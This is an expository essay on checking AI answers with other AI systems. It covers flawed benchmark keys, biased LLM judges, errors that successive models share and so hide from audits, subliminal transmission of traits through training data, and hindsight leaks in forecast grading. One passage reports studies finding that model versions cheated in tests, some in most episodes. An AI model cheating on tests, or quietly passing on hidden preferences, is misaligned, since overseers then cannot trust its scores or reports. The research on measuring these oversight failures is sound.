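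## Language models re-examining answers that can be settled

People can also check a language model's answers to many questions outside games by looking up a fact, running code or checking a calculation. Researchers collect such questions in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an answer key for scoring models.

The people who write answer keys make mistakes too. When a new model disagrees with the key, either may be wrong, or the question may have no single right answer. Several teams have used such disagreements to choose which questions to check, and then had people decide whether the model or the key was right.

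### Wrong keys and bad questions

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models. A person inspected each question that at least one model answered differently from the key. Models already scored so high on these benchmarks that many developers blamed the remaining errors on faulty questions.

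That was partly true. In one problem, someone had 14 bags of cookies and the question was how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2. The researchers corrected answers like this one and removed defective questions, such as one with ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later.

They removed 310 of the 3,062 questions (about 10%) in the fourteen benchmarks without images, but corrected only 26 answer keys (less than 1%). Of the 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, 26 were bad and one had a wrong answer key. Questions about photographs were far worse, with 352 of 600 removed.

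The models had also made real mistakes. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" meant. Most models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Before the cleanup, mistakes like this were hard to tell apart from errors in the answer key.

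### Tests that rejected correct code

Coding benchmarks use automated tests instead of a written key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code without seeing the tests. It solves the task only if every test passes. OpenAI helped select the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers.

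OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that weren't in the description. One set of tests would run only if the solution contained a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. A model that failed one of these tasks may still have written good code.

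Success could also be misleading. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A newer model that succeeds where an older one failed may therefore have already seen the answer.

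OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. In the other, experienced engineers, five per task, found 249 broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

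By that time, the best models passed 587 of the tasks, or 80.3%. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so these models must each have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Some tests were so lenient that incomplete solutions passed. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

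### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The organizers accepted only questions that leading models had failed (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). This kept the exam hard, but it also favored questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys. If the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain after filtering. If the models' answers never match the wrong keys, all 50 faulty questions remain too. The filter alone has then raised the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

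In a 2025 review, the research organization FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse used both human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published literature. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully.

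Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts assessed every question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times to show where they disagreed with the answer key. Experts at the Chinese technology company Alibaba then decided which questions to accept, and kept 668 unchanged. Two independent expert teams proposed repairs for another 1,143, and a final expert chose between the proposals or combined them. The other 689 remained uncertain.

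Some of the 1,143 repairs left the answer key unchanged and only improved the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. It could also be hard to decide whether a key was wrong. In one technique, a model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often the second accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. The experts changed this to exactly 100%, which is right if the question is about the algorithm and not about a particular machine.

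Zhai and colleagues tested the effect on the text-only questions. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models, in percent. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
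| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

Correcting the exam didn't change the overall order of the models, but GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on the revised questions. Some of the gain may be artificial, because models had suggested some of the repairs and the new answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give. However, experts made the final decisions.

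### Errors that agreement hides

Reviewing only disagreements is efficient, but it misses faulty questions where every model agrees with the answer key. The models may all misread an ambiguous question the same way its author did, or they may have memorized the wrong answer. Vendrow and colleagues therefore call the number of errors they found "only a lower bound". Depreli's backgammon studies had the same limitation.

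If *h* is the share of faulty questions on which all the models match the key, and reviewers recognize every fault they look at, then

error rate found = true error rate × (1 − *h*)

If *h* is 25%, an audit that finds errors in 12% of the questions has missed errors in another 4%. The audit alone can't reveal *h*, which depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the engineers didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved. Some of those tasks could have tests that accept bad code. Reviewing only failures also biases the scores upwards, because it can uncover correct answers that were marked wrong but misses any bad answers that passed.

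Checking a random sample of the agreements would help. If engineers checked 60 of the 362 tasks and found no flaws, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 362, or about 18 tasks, were flawed. The flaw rate for the whole benchmark would then be between 16.4% and 20%. The SWE-Bench Pro audit ran its filter on every task, including those that models had passed, but engineers saw only the flagged ones. The experts who screened Humanity's Last Exam looked at every question, whether or not the models agreed with the key.

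### Changing the judge

Answers written in ordinary prose are hard to check automatically against an answer key, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests these judges on answers already known to be right or wrong. GPT-4o did no better than chance with a simple prompt. The newer o3-mini was right 81% of the time when it reasoned at length and 71% when it reasoned briefly.

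A new judge can change a ranking. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests assistants that handle several kinds of input, had three judges grade the same models' answers. For two of those models, the average scores were:

| Judge | MiMo-V2-Omni | Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 |
| GLM-5 | 53.4 | 49.6 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.6 | 53.8 | −0.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which is newer than GPT-5, reverses the order and puts Qwen ahead, but by only 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to show that Qwen is better. GLM-5, which is newer still, puts MiMo further ahead than GPT-5 did. The reversal is therefore stronger evidence that the ranking was uncertain than that either judge is right.

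*ProactBench* (2026) found a larger shift when the judge changed, though the same model stayed first. It tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user didn't ask for. On one part of the test, the original judge, GPT-5.4, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.9%, 25.5 percentage points ahead of the next model. The lead was 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6, which put a different model second.

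Almost all of the change came from GPT-5.5's score, which fell to 35.7% and 33.7% under the two new judges. If those judges had just been stricter, the runner-up should have lost points too, but it scored between 27% and 29% under all three. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.4 mildly prefers the style of its own family. GPT-5.4 may also have recognized good answers that the other judges missed, and the scores alone can't rule that out. The same question applies to the backgammon programs that ranked first when their own family supplied the rollouts, although the effect there was much smaller.

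Average scores can be stable even when judges disagree about individual answers. *OmniaBench* (2026) had five judges, ranging from GPT-4.1 to Claude Opus 4.7, grade the same task attempts by AI agents. The overall scores changed little from judge to judge, but agreement on individual grading criteria was only moderate (0.573, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For about one attempt in twenty, the judges' scores differed on average by more than a quarter of the maximum.

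Scores from different judges are also hard to compare directly. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), where a model can question the judge while it solves a maths problem, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge. It beat both rival models under every judge, but a developer who changed judges between two releases could mistake a shift of nearly ten points for progress. Regrading the old answers with the new judge avoids this.

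### Checking a proof without a stronger mathematician

In mathematics, a judge can check an answer it could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Formal proofs extend this idea to theorems. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

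Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on why a step is useful or how anyone thought of it.

In November 2026, this method settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read carefully.

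Certification took a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the process. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts review, into a separate file. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

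*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption of the proof's own conclusion. One of the independent checkers finished checking the full proof in about 28 minutes.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In Go, a referee program from the same family as the program it judges would be more likely to share its errors. Here the assistant only operated the checkers, which other people could run without it.

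The checkers could still be flawed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug in Lean's logic of the kind that could let a false proof through. Two of the checkers for the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

A proof checker can't replace a referee for every question, because it needs a complete formal proof. If a proof fails, the theorem may still be true. And the checker has no proof to check for a forecast, a medical decision or a Go move whose consequences nobody has worked out.

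### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians intend. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A natural-looking Lean version makes the claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but nobody could prove it because it is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

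Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only about two dozen lines to read for the Riemann hypothesis, including the axioms and related theorems about other functions. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except for the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which would otherwise make the statement false.

The formal statement also excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The first announced version of the statement didn't exclude 1, and two mathematicians pointed out the risk. If the assigned value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false even if the hypothesis itself were true. Someone therefore had to check the value, which is about −0.977, so the exclusion makes no difference.

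Other statements take much longer to read. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine the meaning of the formal statement. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and considered the successful proof the best evidence that the statement is correct. An error in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

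A correct proof can also establish less than its readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

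## How often a successor repeats its predecessor's mistakes

Few answers outside mathematics can be verified with a proof checker, so developers often use one language model to check another's answers. The value of this check depends on how often both models get the same questions wrong.

### An audit with and without shared errors

Suppose a predecessor gets 10% of a large set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and its successor gets 5% wrong. An auditor who doesn't know the answers treats every disagreement between the two as a possible mistake by the predecessor. When both models get a question wrong, they give the same answer, so the auditor misses the error.

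With independent errors, both models are wrong on 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the questions. The table compares this with two cases in which the successor shares more of its errors with the predecessor:

| | Independent errors | Half of the successor's errors shared | Four fifths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (% of questions) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Only the predecessor wrong (% of questions) | 9.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
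| Only the successor wrong (% of questions) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Disagreements (% of questions) | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Disagreements that are predecessor errors (%) | 68 | 75 | 86 |
| Predecessor errors caught (%) | 95 | 75 | 60 |

As the successor's mistakes overlap more with its predecessor's, the share of the predecessor's mistakes that the audit misses rises from 5% to 40%. The audit still appears to improve, because a reviewer finds that 86% of the disagreements are real mistakes by the predecessor, up from 68%.

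The disagreement rate is also a poor estimate of the predecessor's error rate. It overstates the true 10% when errors are independent and understates it when the models share four fifths of the successor's errors. It is correct in the middle column only because the successor happens to raise as many false alarms as it misses errors.

An auditor can't tell from the answers alone which column applies. A disagreement rate of 7% could also come from a predecessor that is wrong on 5.2% of questions and a successor that is independently wrong on 2%. To estimate how often their errors overlap, the auditor needs some questions with known answers.

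### Measuring similar mistakes

Simple agreement between two models says little about their errors, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds chance:

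similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance that the two models would give the same answer to a question if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each possible answer, adding up the products for each question, and averaging these sums over all questions.

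Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer, and each question has *k* options, then

expected agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

In the audit example, if both models are always certain of their answers, the expected agreement is 86%. Independent models agree at exactly that rate, so their similarity is 0. If the predecessor also makes four fifths of the successor's errors, the two models agree on 93% of questions, and their similarity is (0.93 − 0.86) / 0.14 = 0.5.

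This measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. But it assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one of them is a popular misconception, models that choose it independently will look similar.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects a judge's verdicts. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in their own words and nine models judge the answers without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

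Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because a more accurate model earns higher scores and also tends to resemble a good judge. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after correcting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

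*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from more than 350 models. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

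When two models both answer a question wrongly, an audit can still detect the failure if their answers differ, because the disagreement alerts the auditor. On the first leaderboard, the answers differed in only 40% of those cases. This measure doesn't show how often both models fail on the same question.

Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each developer as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared errors as correct. In the audit example, this happens only when the models share more than half of the judge's errors. A successor is usually stronger than its predecessor, so it is likely to overstate the predecessor's accuracy in the same way.

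### The trend with capability

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the increase.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more mistakes, though the size of the effect varied. On one leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the other leaderboard, higher accuracy added 5 points, sharing a developer added 6.6, and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6.

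*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a large overlap in the errors of much newer models. It tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

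These figures are close to the last column of the audit example, where the error correlation is 0.54 and shared errors are eight times as common as they would be if errors were independent. An overlap of four fifths is therefore realistic for some pairs of leading models. But the three models were competing models from the same period, not successive generations, and each made only about 30 errors.

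Adding more judges helps less when their errors overlap. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

By this formula, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

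Some of the measured overlap may come from errors in the answer key. Suppose two models are each wrong on 6% of yes-or-no questions, independently, and 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. Both models usually answer correctly on those questions, so both count as mistaken. Their errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.21, although the real correlation is zero.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the ten weaker judges, which made so many real errors that a few false ones had little effect. The leading models made far fewer errors, so wrong labels could affect their correlation much more.

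Greater agreement between models can also mean that they are all getting better. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between models from 2024 and 0.178 between models from 2026. An earlier version of the paper concluded that greater capability increased models' agreement only with each other. The researchers withdrew that claim after they measured agreement with human readers and found that it had risen by a similar factor.

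### How a lineage could pass on errors

Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. They may also fail together just because a question is hard. To separate these explanations, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues tested 18 models from six families (*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, 2026). For each pair, they used the other 16 models' failures to estimate a question's difficulty, then measured how much more often the pair failed together than that difficulty predicted. They gave more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

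Significant links remained within model families, such as Llama, and between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models that shared more of their errors. The study doesn't identify the cause, which could be shared data, similar training methods or both. In Go, Leela Zero and KataGo learned from separate games and still had the same weakness with circular groups, so similar training methods can be enough to produce a shared weakness.

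A successor may also learn directly from its predecessor's answers. Goel and colleagues trained a larger model (the student) on answers from a smaller one, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers. On test questions that this copy got right and the smaller model got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It was wrong the other 28.1% of the time, even though the larger model could have learned to answer these questions correctly.

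Training on a predecessor's output can transmit more than its answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
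2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains something else.
3. They train a student model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

After training on the teacher model's output, the student model sometimes names the teacher's favorite animal far more often than before. If a bias in judgment could spread the same way, removing the predecessor's visible mistakes from the training data would not be enough to keep the bias out of the successor.

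But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt.

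These experiments concern favorite animals, not errors of judgment. The student models also started from existing models, while a new generation often starts from newly trained weights. Subliminal learning could therefore pass on errors, but there is little evidence that it explains the overlap between leading models.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks a preference for owls as the process repeats over ten generations of Qwen models. In one run, the models' answers became much more predictable. Their median perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, fell from 15.7 in the first generation to 7.2 in the tenth.

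A commercial model family's tendency to cheat can persist across versions or change suddenly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared how often 44 model versions cheated in tests. Model family explained 30.6% of the variation in cheating rates. Six versions of Kimi each cheated in 78% to 95% of episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while the other Claude versions averaged 51%. Each family comes from a different developer, so the persistence may reflect a company's training methods rather than inheritance from one model to the next.

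*ProbeLLM* (2026) looked for groups of related failures in successive OpenAI models. It found 16 groups in GPT-3.5 and five in GPT-5.2, while the error rate on its test questions fell from 75% to 29%. Newer models had therefore stopped making whole categories of mistakes, although some weaknesses persisted.

### Judges that prefer related models

When a question has no single correct answer, a judge's preferences can affect the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor models trained on the judges' own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies against one another.

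The researchers' score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. If a student wins 60% of its comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% above that average. They calculate this percentage for both students and take the mean.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the two judges, the score was 23.6% for students based on Mistral and 27.9% for those based on Qwen. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. Two judges that favor the same student to the same degree also produce a score of zero, so a score near zero doesn't prove that either judge is fair.

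The bias was smaller when the judge was only a relative of the model that had written the training data:

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Data writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

The last row is encouraging for audits across generations, but the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older than the models that generated the data. The result may not apply to a newer judge.

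Style accounts for part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers when asked, so they can favor a related model without identifying it.

Judges also tend to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Scores alone can hide this preference when a judge is strict. One judge, Terra, gave its own answer 0.75 points less than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but it was even stricter with the competing answers and ranked its own above 93.7% of them.

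Not every study finds that judges prefer related models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers to control for real differences in quality. None of the three model families it tested showed a significant preference for its own answers, and the largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations. In backgammon, however, a same-family referee gave its relatives a small advantage, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each pair of judge and judged model.

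### Finding a more independent judge

A judge from another family can help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, having them check their own answers, those of relatives and those of unrelated models. They measured the benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and 85% of the answers that pass the check are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from another family. The more closely a checker's solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Additional training in reasoning made models better at checking other families but worse at checking themselves.

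Checks were more useful for Sudoku and mathematics than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku or a factorization is easier to check than to find, but a model usually can't check a fact without knowing it. The rules of Sudoku also provide evidence that doesn't depend on what either model learned in training.

Among the strongest models, switching to a different developer may not be enough to avoid repeated mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

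The smaller models' independence comes at a price, because they were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. Those averages allow a rough estimate of how well each would audit a leading model:

| Auditor | Errors caught (%) | Disagreements that are real errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another provider | 52 | 50 |
| Smaller open-weight model | 57 | 18 |

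The weaker auditor catches slightly more errors, but more than four in five of its objections are wrong, so it is useful only if someone can check them with little effort. Combining both kinds of judge didn't solve the problem either. A panel of 11 reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

An auditor can also choose models by how differently they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of answers from 38 models with a program like those that make zip files. Two answers with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they found that models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. When groups of five models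 answered by majority vote, those chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

Requiring judges from two providers to agree helps mainly when one of the judges is poor. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 comparisons between AI systems for which human judgments were available. Requiring a second provider's judge to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. But Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right in 22 cases and wrong in the same one, so requiring them to agree did not improve accuracy. Haiku and a weaker judge, Luna, agreed on only eight conclusions, of which seven were right.

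The most direct remedy is a set of examples with trusted answers. Li and colleagues used human-labeled examples to adjust GPT-4's verdicts on answers from models trained on its output. This reduced their measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while instructing the judge to avoid bias didn't help. Kuai and colleagues used such examples to weight three judges by accuracy and correct for their shared errors, which raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so correcting for shared errors added only 0.1 percentage points.

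## Forecasts whose outcomes arrive late

Trusted answers are the best correction for a biased judge, but a forecast has no answer until the event happens or the deadline passes. Suppose a model in 2024 gave a treaty a 70% chance of coming into force by 2030. A stronger model can assess today whether 70% was reasonable, years before anyone can check either of them. Even the outcome won't show whether 70% was reasonable, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

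### How many outcomes it takes

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Much of any score is luck. If the true chance of the event is *q*, then

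expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is small. When the true chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.22 for a forecast of 80%. On a single question, the 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of this luck. If one always gives the true probability and the other is off by *p* − *q*, their average gap reaches twice its standard error after about

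16 × *q*(1 − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)²

questions. With a true chance of 70%, the formula gives:

| Second forecaster's error (percentage points) | Expected gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 336 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 1,344 |

Even then, chance would hide the gap about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes twice as many questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the tournament that first identified "superforecasters" (people with exceptionally accurate records), similarly estimates that separating skill from lucky guesses takes around 100 questions. That many questions took the tournament nine months.

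The formula assumes independent questions, but many forecasts depend on the same few events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who treats one presidential candidate's victory as certain has a fair chance of ranking first, ahead of someone who weighs both possibilities. Hundreds of questions that depend on the same election may provide little more evidence than a few.

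The average Brier score also gives little weight to rare events. In another of their examples, half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others scores 0.125. Someone who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. An audit of long-range forecasts about disasters could therefore miss skill at predicting rare events, which is the most valuable skill in that setting.

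### A referee that knows the result

KataGo can evaluate AlphaGo's move 37 without knowing who won the game. But a language model trained in 2026 may have learned what happened in 2025, and that knowledge can affect how it judges a forecast from 2024. Because of this hindsight contamination, the model grades the outcome while appearing to grade the reasoning, much like the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments.

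Even a slight leak of outcomes to the successor can make an audit look successful. Suppose a predecessor correctly gives each of a set of events a 70% chance, and nobody could have made better forecasts at the time. The successor then moves each forecast a fifth of the way towards the known result, to 76% for events that happened and 56% for events that didn't. These changes look like ordinary differences of opinion, but they improve the average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.13.

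Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before every model's training data ended, and the rest happened after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have been about equally accurate on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the accuracy gap.

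A comparison of two models suggests that any extra difficulty in the later questions isn't the main explanation. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead.

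The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leak. In 98.8% of cases, models trained specifically to reason did not mention later events, but their accuracy on the two groups differed by 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Li and colleagues had the models make forecasts, not grade them, but a grader also needs some idea of the right probability, so the same leak should affect its verdicts.

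### Leaks through old questions and old web pages

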